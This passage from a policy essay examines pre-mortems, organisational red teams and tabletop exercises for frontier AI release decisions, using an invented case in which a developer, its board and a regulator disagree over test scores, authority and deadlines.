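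*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), the largest set of studies, is less encouraging. It reports three experiments and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Imagining failure lowered their confidence, as in the earlier work. But people who imagined failing attributed the result to things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, more than people who imagined succeeding did. They were also no more likely to do anything to improve their results. This lack of action matters less than the shifting of blame, because a basketball fan can do little about the playoffs. If individuals shift blame to protect themselves over a fantasy football team, companies and public bodies will probably do the same over a dangerous product.

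### Two failures, and several parties

Klein designed his method for one team with one plan that everyone present hopes to carry out. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), guessed that a pre-mortem on a plan about to be adopted would lead people to adjust it but not to abandon it. Susan Lesser, a consultant who has led many pre-mortems, told FM magazine that the person in charge must understand that a worthwhile project has to go forward. The assumption that the plan will go ahead doesn't suit a release decision, because delaying the model is one of the options.

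Mark Beasley, a professor of risk management, told the magazine that some could instead argue that the method makes organisations too averse to risk. This complaint has some force, because participants who explain only how a release did harm will come away with many reasons to delay and none to proceed.

To address both problems, the exercise needs a second story, in which the developer's decision to hold the model back proved to be the mistake. Farnam Street describes a related version, in which one group explains why a project was a disaster and another why it was a great success. For a release, a second failure is more useful than a success because it makes people think about the harm that delay can cause. The other change is to have management, the board and the regulator each write a separate explanation of both failures. There appears to be no published trial of this version, so the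 case for it rests on the research above and on what the exercise can reveal when applied to an example.

In the invented case, all three parties receive the same file, with both test scores (6 and 9 out of 20), the framework's wording and the two deadlines. The facilitator then reads out the first story, in which the developer released the model to everyone two days before the rival's launch, and six months later criminals used it to shut down several hospitals. In the second story, the developer held the model back for four months, and everybody now regards that as a serious mistake. The organisers leave out the causes because the participants have to find them. Half of each party starts with the second story, so that the order does not favour either.

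Suppose that the parties put these reasons at the top of their lists:

| | Released, and did harm | Held back, and that was the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Attackers got past the filters with a technique that no tester had tried. | We waited for the regulator's approval, and our customers went to the rival. |
| Board | Management set the launch date before we saw the outside tester's result. | The regulator stopped the launch, and we never asked what would satisfy it. |
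| Regulator | The developer compared the wrong score with its threshold. | The developer shelved the model over a comment that we meant as advice. |

The answers about the delay are incompatible. Management was waiting for an approval, the board believed that the regulator had forbidden the launch, and the regulator thought it had only given advice. The file leaves the regulator's authority over the launch open, and each party filled that gap differently without noticing. The story about the harmful release would not have exposed this disagreement, because in that story the developer launches before the regulator's comment is due.

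Management blames the harmful release on the filters, and the regulator blames it on the choice of score. Both could be right, so the facilitator asks whether the release would have been justified if the filters had held. Management may say yes, arguing that good safeguards make the exact score unimportant. The regulator may say no, because it wants the stronger protections in place before anybody knows whether the filters will hold. They would then disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and more testing of the model might not help. Management's answer is also hard to reconcile with a claim that 6 out of 20 puts the model safely below the threshold, because filters only matter this much if the model behind them can do serious damage.

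The board's complaint is about who knew what and when. Management might reply that the directors had never asked for outside results. A rule that such results go to the board before anyone sets a release date would resolve this dispute, whatever the model can do.

The parties can give different reasons without disagreeing, since they have different jobs and know different things. In *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, Bettin, Steelman and colleagues describe two pre-mortems they held on a video-tutoring service for rural people with little computer experience. The team's software developers and its specialists in human-centred design had been worrying about quite separate risks. To see which reasons were shared, each of the six members read theirs out, and the others raised a hand if they had written the same one. In about an hour and a half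 they collected 30 possible failures. One was that a librarian might make the device sound hard to use, and the team realised that it had only worked with enthusiastic librarians.

For a release, the parties can read one another's lists and mark each reason as possible or impossible. If management had overlooked the regulator's reason but accepts it on reading it, the exercise has filled a gap in management's knowledge. If management rejects the reason, the facilitator has found a disagreement and can ask what evidence or rule would settle it. The facilitator should also ask why a list is almost empty. A regulator who can think of almost nothing to write about the delay may not believe that caution can be a mistake, or may know little about the developer's customers.

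Gandhi and colleagues' results are a reason to treat such lists with some care. Nearly every reason in the table blames somebody else, which could reflect self-protection as easily as conviction. The facilitator can therefore require each party to give at least one reason that was within its own control. Management might admit that it booked the launch event before the outside tests finished, and the regulator might admit that it took ten days to read a file it could have read in three. No experiment seems to have tested whether people answer such a request honestly.

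### Long lists, blind spots and guarded answers

EFCOG examined 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility. They identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each, and one identified 60. Nineteen of the projects later graded their risks, and about 40 per cent of those from the pre-mortems were rated low. If three parties each wrote 32 reasons for each of two stories, they would have 192 reasons to discuss, too many for an afternoon.

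EFCOG's remedy is to give every participant the same number of sticky notes, say three, to place on the risks that worry them most. If there are several parties, the facilitator should count each party's votes separately. A combined total would hide a reason that the regulator ranks first and everybody else ignores, which is a promising place to look for a disagreement. The votes measure worry, not probability. To learn what each party would actually decide, the organisers need sealed judgements (decisions with reasons that people write down privately before any discussion).

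Ranking cannot help with a failure that nobody thought of. At Savannah River, later reviews found 26 per cent of the risks on the projects' registers, and that figure excludes any risks the reviews also missed. The other 74 per cent does not prove that the pre-mortem beats other methods, because the contractors were assessing their own practice without a comparison group. The later reviewers knew more about the projects and used lists of common risks as prompts. Bettin and colleagues also suggest combining the pre-mortem with such lists, and warn that the pre-mortem does not guarantee completeness.

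In May 2026, a group of managers, directors and AI officials would probably not have thought of the events that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5, but an export lawyer or somebody from Amazon might have. EFCOG recommends inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project, to think of causes the others would miss. Organisers can also hand out a list of causes from real disputes, but only after the participants have finished their own lists, or many will copy from it. Gallop's torpedo trial gives some hope that a pre-mortem finds causes that ordinary discussion does not, although a pre-mortem can only draw on what the participants know.

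They may also know more than they are willing to write. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) describe in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* how they used the method on US defence strategies and found it valuable. Miller led about two dozen such reviews of military concepts, and the reviewers learned something new every time. But Miller and Rosenblum feared that internal opponents would use the list of problems to attack a strategy, that the list would leak to the press or Congress, or that participants would water the plan down in a futile effort to remove all risk. So they held their pre-mortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record.

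A pre-mortem is riskier for a developer when a regulator is in the room. California can enforce a company's own safety framework, so a sheet on which an employee blames a disaster on management's choice of the lower score could become evidence against the company. Officials who suspect that a foreign group has used an earlier model, as some reportedly did in June, may also be unable to write that down in front of the developer. EFCOG suggests that the outsider at a pre-mortem could be an Energy Department official, but it has no data on how an official's presence affects what people write.

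Miller and Rosenblum's solution does not transfer well, because parties who write separately need something on paper to compare. Each party could instead hold its own pre-mortem first and pass on only the reasons it is willing to share. A neutral facilitator could remove personal names from those reasons, though if there is only one regulator, everybody will know which ones came from it. Each party would probably withhold its most sensitive reasons, but its own staff would at least have heard them. Alternatively, a retired official could play the regulator. The developer's staff could then speak more freely, but they would learn only how a former official reads the rules, and the serving one may read them differently.

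## Red-teaming the decision process

In the pre-mortem of the invented case, the three parties gave conflicting accounts of the regulator's power over the launch. A pre-mortem can expose such a conflict but can't show which account is right, because the participants work from memory and imagination. An organisational red team reads the documents, asks each party why it believes its account, and looks for where the arrangement would fail.

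### Listing what has to be true

An oversight arrangement works only if a number of things are true that people rarely check. For instance, directors have to see a worrying result before the launch, and whoever may stop the launch has to be reachable that day. Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, sets out a procedure for finding and testing such assumptions. He wrote it for boards that are about to commit their organisation to using AI, so it needs some adapting for a model release. It has six parts:

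- mission alignment: whether the plan serves the organisation's purpose (for a release, whether anything besides a rival's launch explains the date);
- assumption mapping: what must be true for the plan to succeed, and how good the evidence for it is;
- dependency stress testing: what happens if one supplier fails, or several fail together (for a release, if the only outside tester drops out);
- economic fragility: whether the business case survives lower benefits and higher costs (for a release, what a month's delay would really cost);
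- regulatory exposure: whether somebody knows each legal duty, is responsible for it, and has evidence that the company will meet it on time;
- accountability boundaries: who can explain, intervene, override, approve and put things right.

Assumption mapping and tracing authority matter most for an oversight arrangement. The team records each assumption in a register, along with the decision that depends on it, the evidence for it, and the person responsible for that evidence. Each entry also has a falsification condition, an observable event that would show the assumption to be false. For example, "the board hears about serious results in time" is hard to dispute until the team adds that it would be false if even one past result had reached the board after management scheduled the launch.

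Janssen grades the evidence for each assumption on a six-point scale. An assumption is "documented" if current, traceable evidence supports it, and "tested" if a pilot, simulation, audit or independent review supports it. It is "inferred" if it rests on similar cases or expert judgement, and "asserted" if somebody has merely stated it. It is "contradicted" if there is evidence against it, and "unknown" if the evidence is missing or somebody is withholding it. The team reports an "unknown" as a finding in its own right.

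People may not follow a written rule, as the GPT-4 test in India showed. A red team should therefore grade a written rule as documented, and as tested only if it worked in an earlier release or a realistic rehearsal.

Janssen acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the six-part model across organisations. He proposes applying it to past failures, having boards decide with and without it, comparing how independent reviewers grade the same assumptions, and trying it on a live decision. The comparison of reviewers should come first, because if two reviewers grade the same evidence differently, the result of a red-team review depends on who is on the team. Past failures would be weaker evidence, because reviewers who know what went wrong will easily find the assumption that mattered.

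### The invented case: four assumptions

Suppose that a red team reads the developer's safety framework, the board's rules, the regulator's letter and the file on the developer's previous model, and then interviews people separately. Its register might contain these entries:

| Assumption | Evidence | Grade | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head of safety decides whether 9 of 20 is "about half". | She believes so, but the framework names nobody. | Asserted | The chief executive claims the same power. |
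| The developer's own test result counts. | Staff had their own tests in mind when they wrote the threshold. | Inferred | Management relied on an outside result for the previous model. |
| A release to vetted users does not need board approval. | The board must approve "a release", a term that its rules do not define. | Asserted | The directors who adopted the rule meant it to cover limited releases. |
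| If the regulator does not comment within ten working days, the developer may launch. | The letter sets the period but not what follows. | Asserted | The regulator confirms that silence is not consent. |

Whoever interprets "about half" in effect sets the threshold for this model. The team can easily test the first assumption by privately asking each senior person which score out of 20 would cross the threshold and whose answer would prevail. If the head of safety says 9 and the chief executive says 10, they disagree about the threshold. If each also expects to make the final decision, they disagree about authority too, and agreeing on a number would only postpone that dispute until the next model.

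However, the wording may never come up, because it matters only if the outside tester's score of 45 per cent is used. The developer's own score is 30 per cent, which few people would call about half, and the average of the two is 37.5 per cent, which is still some way short. So whoever chooses the score may settle the question before anyone with formal authority considers it, and that person could be an analyst preparing a summary for management. The red team should find out who writes that summary and whether it includes both scores. The file on the previous model is also useful. If management cited an outside result then because it was favourable, it can't easily dismiss an unfavourable one now.

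The board's rule depends on what counts as a "release". Directors may be content to let management approve a trial with a dozen vetted companies, since the developer can monitor those users and end the trial. But a vetted group can grow, as Anthropic's Glasswing programme did. The team can list the stages, from use by the developer's own staff to general release, and ask the directors at which stage or number of users they expect to vote.

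The regulator's silence could mean that it consents, has no view, or has not finished its review. The team should also ask when the ten days begin, because the regulator may start counting only once it considers the file complete. If the outside tester's result arrives on the eighth day, the regulator may want to restart the count. A written answer from one official might not settle the matter, since other officials may disagree, as happened with GPT-5.6. If the regulator refuses to answer, perhaps because the ambiguity gives it leverage, the team grades the assumption as unknown, so the board at least knows that launching on the eleventh day would be risky.

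### The invented case: who can stop what

To trace authority, the team goes through the release step by step and asks who can explain what happened, who can stop the process, who can override that person, and who gives the final approval. Suppose that the interviews produce these answers:

| Step | Explain | Stop | Override | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the scores with the threshold | Testing staff | Head of safety | Chief executive | Nobody named |
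| Release to vetted users | Head of safety | Chief executive; perhaps the board | Unclear | Chief executive |
| Release to everyone | Chief executive | Board; perhaps the regulator | Unclear | Board |

The head of safety can stop the process when the scores come in, but the chief executive can override her. If neither is required to tell the board, it may approve the general release without learning that she objected. A duty to report every override to the board would close this gap without taking any power from the chief executive.

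The team should also record how quickly each person can act. A board that next meets in three weeks cannot stop a launch two weeks away unless somebody calls a special meeting, so the team should find out who may call one. Speed also matters when withdrawing a model after release. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to do so in June, so a red team could ask who at the developer could make and carry out that decision at night.

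### What experiments on assigned critics have found

A red team is assigned to criticise, and Time describes it as a whole group with the job of a devil's advocate. Researchers have studied assigned criticism for decades, mainly by comparing three ways of reaching a group decision. In devil's advocacy, according to Oxford University Press' *How strategists are improving team decision-making processes* (2020), one or more members point out the flaws and risks of an option. In dialectical inquiry, the group divides into two camps that argue for and against the idea. In the consensus approach, the group talks until its members agree.

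Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus. Groups analysed a business case, and judges rated their recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Both forms of structured conflict led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to work together again and more inclined to accept the decision. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers. Structured conflict again led to better decisions and lower acceptance, but its two forms did not differ. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg,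 1989) suggests that consensus groups did worse because they left some of their members' knowledge unused. Their work was no better than their members' individual average, whereas groups that used either form of structured conflict did better than theirs.

Later experiments had mixed results on which form is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task and found that devil's advocacy led to better assumptions but took longer. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, replaced the business case with a computer game, played by 16 groups of four students and eight groups of four managers. Groups that used dialectical inquiry invested more in factories and research, and participants liked both forms of conflict better than consensus, the opposite of the 1986 result.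 However, each of the four conditions had only two groups of managers, and the higher investment was not necessarily better.

De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise a 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk, in which people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. They also warn that the benefits of conflict break down as it intensifies. A red team can lower the risk of intense conflict by writing its findings about rules and roles rather than named people.

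*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019), a review of 52 studies, reports that the experiments favour devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. It also notes that the experiments left out leadership. That is a serious omission for model releases, because a critic inside a developer may be challenging a plan that belongs to the person who decides on promotions.

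#### Sincere and assigned dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an assigned critic could replace someone who really disagrees. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) contains her account of two experiments. In one, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, and every participant initially favoured less than $150,000. Each then read arguments that seemed to come from the other three, but the experimenters had written them in advance. Some participants met no opposition. Others read one person's case for a high award, presented either as her real opinion or as a devil's advocate role the experimenter had asked her to play. The arguments were identical in both versions.

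Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter wrote the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts defending their original position, so the advocate seems to have made them surer of it.

In the other experiment, groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with an accomplice who followed a script. She played either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate. When she played devil's advocate, the others either didn't know her real opinion, knew that she disagreed with what she argued, or knew that she agreed with it. Only sincere dissent led participants to propose more solutions and more creative ones. A devil's advocate who was known to believe her own arguments did no better than the other advocates.

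These experiments measured thoughts and proposals, and neither tested whether a group made the right decision. Nemeth's account also gives no sample sizes, so it is hard to tell how strong the evidence is that the advocates did not differ. But *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports a similar result from 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately chosen the same option, and in others one had chosen differently. Half the groups used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

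The findings are compatible on the main point. Schweiger and his colleagues compared assigned criticism with consensus, while Nemeth compared it with sincere criticism, so an assigned critic may be better than none and still worse than a real opponent. Groups may also be able to combine assigned and sincere criticism. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied whether groups keep putting money into a losing course of action. That tendency weakened over several decisions in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. A developer that has spent heavily on a model and announced a release date faces the same temptation to continue.

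### Choosing the team

Many of a red team's findings can be checked whether or not the red team sincerely believes them. If it says the board's rules fail to define "release", a director can read the rules. Nemeth's results matter more for findings that rest on judgement, such as a claim that the outside tester's score should count. Management can dismiss that claim as part of the exercise if it comes from someone assigned to object.

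The team should therefore include people who already have doubts. In the invented case, it might include one of the outside testers, an employee who wanted a stricter threshold, and a manager who considers the framework too cautious. Without that manager, the team would probably look only for ways the arrangement could let a dangerous model through, and miss ways it could hold back a useful one. The team also needs a lawyer to read the rules. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract, similarly recommends experts with different knowledge over artificial dissenters, who have little to gain from pressing an unpopular argument.

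There is still a good argument for assigning the role. As Time points out, people need not fear raising concerns if criticism is a routine part of planning. An assignment protects a junior employee who has doubts she would otherwise never volunteer. But in Nemeth's second experiment, an advocate who believed what she argued lost her influence once the others knew she had been given the role, which suggests that assigning it also makes criticism less persuasive. A possible compromise is to ask team members to investigate the arrangement instead of opposing it, and to leave them free to report that a rule works. It is a reasonable guess that colleagues would take such a report more seriously, but no experiment described here tried this approach.

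The Catholic Church went further and invited an outsider when it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood. It had abolished the traditional office of devil's advocate in 1983, but it heard the writer Christopher Hitchens, one of her fiercest critics. It decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he still improved the scrutiny of the evidence, though nobody can verify this.

Chanin and Simko propose an exchange in which each side argues for the other's recommendation. Management would present the regulator's case for waiting, and the regulator would present management's case for launching. By Nemeth's reasoning, such role-play is unlikely to change anyone's mind. It could still expose a misunderstanding, because the regulator can say at once whether management has described its position correctly.

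### Who appoints the team, and what happens to its findings

Even a sincere critic may go easy on her employer. *Devil's Advocacy Within Organisations* (Ellerman, 2025) compares organised criticism inside companies with opposing lawyers in court and a loyal opposition in politics. The argument is conceptual. The comparison also shows that companies lack an incentive that politics provides, because an opposition party gains power if its criticism succeeds, while an employee who embarrasses the chief executive may suffer for it.

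Janssen tries to remove the worst of these pressures with rules. The board's audit committee, or a similar independent committee, appoints the team and records its scope in the minutes, and management cannot narrow it later. The team must not report to the person whose plan it examines, advise on carrying the plan out, or profit if the plan goes ahead. It presents its findings directly to the committee. If somebody refuses it a document, it reports the refusal. Janssen concedes that a team can still grow dependent on the organisation it reviews. An outside firm, for example, may hope to be hired again.

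Management may correct factual errors but may not delete, soften or rewrite a finding. Suppose the team concludes that the outside tester's score should count because management relied on such a score for the previous model. Management can point out that the team has misread a date. If it argues that the whole finding is an error because the two tests were not comparable, that is a judgement and belongs in its separate written reply. A simple way to separate corrections from judgements is to accept a correction only if it cites a document.

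The directors then read the finding and the reply together and decide whether to approve the release, approve it with conditions, defer it, have management redesign the plan, or reject it. They record their reasons, the assumptions that remain weak, and the events that would make them reconsider. If they side with management, the record shows that they knew of the objection. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls the exercise "performative" if nobody tracks the problems and checks the fixes afterward.

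A red team's written record could become evidence against the directors, which gives them a reason not to appoint a red team at all. Miller and Rosenblum did without a written record in their pre-mortems, but a red team can't easily do the same because its findings are only as good as the documents and interviews they cite. It can still limit the record to rules, evidence and decisions, and leave out speculation about motives.

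Janssen's design has a larger weakness when the exercise tests oversight, because the board is one of the parties being examined. Directors who appoint the team and receive its report may be reluctant to hear that they meet too rarely or ask too few questions. The auditor promised under the White House accord would not solve this, since it also reports to a board committee. The developer and the regulator could appoint a team jointly, with each free to correct facts about itself but not to edit the findings. However, each might disclose less to the team, knowing that the other will read the report.

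A more workable division is for the board to keep findings about the developer's internal rules and send the regulator those only it can resolve, such as what its silence after ten days means. The regulator could have its own procedures examined in the same way. A team appointed by the developer's board has no power to open the regulator's files and would have to grade much of what it wants to know about the regulator as unknown.

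## Building and running a tabletop exercise on a release decision

A red team can establish that the developer's safety framework names nobody to interpret "about half". In an interview, the head of safety and the chief executive can only say what they expect to do about it. In a tabletop exercise, they have to decide under a deadline, alongside parties who may want something else.

Emergency planners in the United States share a doctrine for exercises, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). It distinguishes tabletop exercises, which are discussions, from games, in which players make decisions under set rules and explore the consequences. An exercise on a model release needs elements of both, because each party should decide separately before any group discussion.

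*A Global Climate-Change Policy Exercise* (Parson, 1996) is an unusually candid account of an exercise that only partly worked. Edward Parson, then at Harvard, ran it in Austria in July 1995 with 25 officials, academics and people from industry and campaign groups. Four teams spent two days playing the leaders of the European Union, Russia, China and the United States, preparing for climate conferences set in 2005 and 2020. Many of Parson's mistakes would be just as easy to make in an exercise on AI.

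### Choosing the question

Under HSEEP, planners write specific, measurable objectives. In one HSEEP example, city staff must send out a public alert within 15 minutes of hearing about a hazardous material spill. A release decision has no such correct answer, but the question behind the exercise can be equally specific. Planners could ask "If the regulator objects on the ninth day, who decides whether the launch goes ahead?", which the parties can answer in conflicting ways, rather than "Are we ready for a dangerous model?", which encourages everybody to say yes.

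Parson wanted his teams to assess the long-term effects of climate policy, negotiate emission limits and work out how to implement them. Participants spent most of their effort negotiating over emission controls and money, drafting text and going between meetings, which left little time for the other two tasks. In a release exercise, managers, directors and officials will also look for a deal, such as a release to fifty firms for a month, and may reach one before anybody finds out why they disagreed. The organisers should therefore ask for decisions and reasons, and either save bargaining for the end or omit it.

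Some organisers would rather teach directors what to decide. In a chapter summarised in the blog post *Parson* (2007), Parson doubts that this works. Such teaching assumes that the designers understand something true and important about the problem that the decision-makers have missed. Few designers could claim that about releases of frontier models, since experts still dispute how to test safeguards.

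### Officeholders or stand-ins

The officeholders would make the real decision. They know how the rules work in practice and can change a rule that turns out to be faulty. But they also have positions to protect. A companion paper, *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (Parson 1996), warns that such participants may refuse to accept the scenario, use the exercise to promote views they hold outside it, or withhold information. If a serving regulator accepts a score of 9 out of 20 in an exercise, others may cite that decision when a real model scores 9.

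Stand-ins have less to protect and are easier to recruit, so organisers can run the same exercise with several groups. However, they can only guess what the officeholders would do. Kelts and Sharma (2024), in *Leveling Up to Responsible AI Through Simulations*, describe an exercise at Fordham Law School about a phone company that was adding an AI assistant to its handsets. They gave professionals unfamiliar roles, so that a lawyer playing an engineer would have to ask questions instead of giving the answer. Participants noticed that their assigned job titles changed their decisions, because they did what they thought someone in that job was supposed to do. A stand-in regulator might likewise be more cautious than a real one.

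A sensible compromise is to run the exercise first with deputies, who know the practice but have less to lose, and then with their superiors. Comparing the two runs is also useful because a deputy may be on duty when an urgent report arrives.

Parson's teams held power collectively, and nobody played a particular leader. This would be a mistake in a release exercise, because it would hide a conflict between the chief executive and the head of safety. Each participant should have a post, and at least two people should play officials from different agencies. The posts also need realistic constraints, such as a sales target or a small testing staff. In a 1990 simulation of an internal market in the British health service, which Parson describes in the companion paper, tight budgets led the new purchasers of care to press hospitals to lower the quality of care, which the planners had not anticipated.

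The choice of parties can also distort the result. Parson concluded that he should have added more developing countries before adding Russia, since China could not represent all the others. An exercise without an investor like Amazon would have a similar gap. One remedy under HSEEP is a simulation cell, a few staff who send messages on behalf of absent organisations.

### What the parties know at the start

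Parson gave every team the same information, but most participants seemed familiar only with the part about their own team, because they had received the scenarios just a week earlier. In a real release, the parties know different things from the start, so a release exercise needs private briefings, which are short documents that only one party sees.

A briefing should contain facts and duties but no opinions. Parson set up the American team to favour geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and the Russian team to favour a way of counting emissions that would have greatly benefited Russia. Neither team promoted its idea with any energy. If they had, the organisers would have learned only that participants follow instructions. A briefing for the regulator should likewise quote the letter that gives it ten working days. Summarising the letter as a power to object would settle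 a question the exercise is meant to examine.

Organisers also have to decide how much to send participants in advance. Australia's National AI Centre, a government body, publishes exercises for ordinary businesses. Its guide for facilitators, *Test your scenario* (2026), recommends that participants first see the scenario on the day, as they would a real event. Parson's experience suggests that people need longer to prepare. Organisers can follow both approaches by sending the safety framework, the board's rules and the relevant law two weeks ahead, since the parties would have them in reality, and keeping the test results and later events secret. The template for the *Critical Infrastructure Tabletop Exercise Program Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, carries a warning not to give the handbook to players because it contains information about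 the scenario.

### Why the scenario should be ambiguous

Suppose that management would hold a model back if the outside tester got it to solve at least 11 of the 20 tasks, the board at least 9, and the regulator at least 7. All three would release the model at a score of 2 and hold it back at 18, so they would seem to agree even though their thresholds are up to four tasks apart. At a score of 8, only the regulator would hold it back, and at 9 the board would too. A score shows a difference between two parties only if it reaches one party's threshold but not the other's.

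The organisers do not know these thresholds beforehand, so they should choose a score near the middle. They should also ask each participant for the lowest score at which they would wait, because two people who would both wait at 9 may disagree at 8.

The same reasoning applies to rules and evidence. If the framework's rule were "ten or more tasks in the outside test", nobody would have to interpret it. Participants would quickly agree on a withdrawal if they read that a bypass unlocks everything the model can do, but they could disagree if they read only that somebody completed two dangerous tasks.

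An exercise should present an ambiguous case with clear instructions. *Build a Smart Exercise and Respond to the Unexpected*, a practitioner's blog post, recommends removing any ambiguity from the objectives and rules of play. If half the participants think they are advising the chief executive and the other half think they are deciding, their answers will differ for reasons unrelated to the release. Missing details can cause the same problem. When a director asks whether the tasks were drawn from public sources, the staff need to give everybody the same prepared answer, or each person will guess.

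The staff's fact sheet should record what the tests showed and leave open whether the model was actually dangerous. If organisers revealed an answer at the end, participants would conclude that whoever guessed correctly had judged well.

Ambiguous scenarios produce more disagreement than a typical release would, so they can't be used to estimate how often the parties would clash. Clear-cut scenarios are useful too. Even when everyone agrees that a model must come down at once, an exercise can show whether anyone knows how to take it down outside working hours.

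### Injects and turns

An inject is a new piece of information that staff give to some or all participants during an exercise. The term comes from exercises in which people respond in real time, but the National AI Centre also uses it for discussions. Injects and the discussion of them take up half of its 60-minute session, and the Centre tells facilitators to use the injects as written. If facilitators improvise, nobody can compare one group's reaction with another's.

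The staff should know what each inject is for. HSEEP planners keep a list of every inject's time, sender, recipient, wording, expected response and objective. They also prepare contingency injects for when participants fail to do something the exercise depends on. In a release exercise, that failure may be the finding, so if management does not tell the board about a bad test result, the staff should record the omission before having a journalist ring a director about the result.

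Who receives an inject matters as much as its content. In the Fordham exercise, problems came to light almost as soon as a decision caused them. Kelts and Sharma consider this unrealistic because reports move through a company slowly and in pieces. A better design is to give the report to one junior or outside person and see how far it gets.

A turn is a part of the exercise set at a particular moment in the story, and it should end with a written decision. Parson left his afternoons largely unstructured, and proposals and side negotiations multiplied until nobody could keep track of them. He concluded that organisers must be willing to cut discussions short and impose a plausible outcome so that the next stage can begin.

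An invented emergency also needs a real time limit and a decision that cannot wait. Parson's scenario for 2020 included a public panic in Europe over a new little ice age. The European team had no urgent decisions to make and no immediate harm to prevent, and it decided that there was no crisis. If participants still think an event is impossible, the facilitator can ask them to write down why, keep the objection for the debrief, and continue.

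Parson had also planned to take his teams through the same decisions twice under different scenarios, but dropped the idea for lack of time. He regretted that, because without a comparison he could not tell which parts of the scenario had produced which reactions. In a short exercise, the facilitator can at least ask participants after each decision what they would have done if one number had been different.

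### Who settles what happens next

When a party acts, someone has to decide the consequences. In an open discussion the participants do this together, while in a game with an umpire a control team does it, using rules, calculations or its own judgement. *Policy Games for Strategic Management*, a book on game design, distinguishes rules, which stay fixed during play, from policies, which the players may change, and notes that a design can be constrained or free.

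Open discussion leaves room for discoveries. Parson's companion paper retells an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about military crisis games in 1964. During a game about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran, a planner realised that Tehran had ten times as much jet fuel as anyone had thought, because aircraft could burn the kerosene that households used for cooking. In a game with a fixed figure for fuel, his remark would have been against the rules. Schelling valued games because they brought up things that nobody would have thought of otherwise.

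But a free discussion can drift, and participants can avoid any difficulty by assuming that the filters will hold or the regulator will be reasonable. Parson had no control team, and later thought that such a team could have kept the afternoons on course and written a harder scenario for the second day.

A release exercise needs an umpire with limited powers. The umpire can decide how long engineers need to repair a filter, what a newspaper prints and what the rival does. The umpire should never decide what the parties are allowed to do. If management launches a model that the regulator has forbidden and the umpire rules that the regulator wins, the umpire has answered the question the exercise was meant to put to the participants. It is better to let both actions stand, so that the model is online and the regulator has declared it illegal, and ask everyone what they would do next.

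The control team can unintentionally bias the result through hints or the consequences it chooses. It can lower that risk by writing the technical rulings beforehand with an engineer who does not know what the organisers hope to find.

### One room or several

Putting all the participants in one room makes the exercise cheap and quick to run. If a director describes a regulator's powers wrongly, the regulator can correct him at once. But sharing a room also removes the delays and gaps in knowledge that did so much damage in the dispute over Claude Fable 5. Kelts and Sharma name this as a weakness of their own exercise, because the people who shape a product are rarely all in one conversation.

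When the parties sit in separate rooms, each has to decide whom to inform and what to leave out, but moving people and messages between rooms takes effort. Parson's teams lost much of their time to it, and the helpers who sat with them were often too busy to answer one another's e-mails. He had eight staff for 25 participants and still called the exercise understaffed.

In an exercise of a few hours, the parties can start each turn apart and finish it together. While apart, they communicate only through short written messages that a staff member carries, which adds a short delay and leaves a record of who told whom what.

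### Facilitating, taking notes and debriefing

The National AI Centre says anyone in an organisation can facilitate, while HSEEP calls for an experienced facilitator. The Centre's advice suits a team of three to five colleagues. If a chief executive and a regulator are present, the facilitator must be able to interrupt both, which someone who works for either of them can hardly do.

The Centre's most useful technique is to ask for specifics. When somebody says "we would check the policy", the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where it is written down. In a release exercise, "we would go to the board" should lead to questions about who can call a meeting, how soon it could be held and how many directors must attend. The Centre also tells facilitators to steer away from technical detail, which is good advice for a discussion of a customer chatbot. In a release exercise, however,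 managers and regulators may disagree about what a test measured, so the facilitator should let them talk long enough to find out.

Experts can end a discussion too soon. At Fordham, when someone with legal knowledge stated the law, the others tended to stop arguing, and some felt less responsible for the decision. One participant suggested giving everyone a card to silence the loudest speaker and a second card to keep a debate open. A facilitator can get much of the same effect by asking people to write down their answers before any legal expert speaks.

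Kelts and Sharma's participants also found it hard to record the reasons for their decisions, because several conversations ran at once. Parson's helpers took notes on the same computers that the teams needed for their climate model. A dedicated note-taker in each room avoids both problems. In a release exercise, the most valuable notes record when each party learned a fact, who claimed a power, which rule they cited for it, and any remark such as "I thought you had to ask us".

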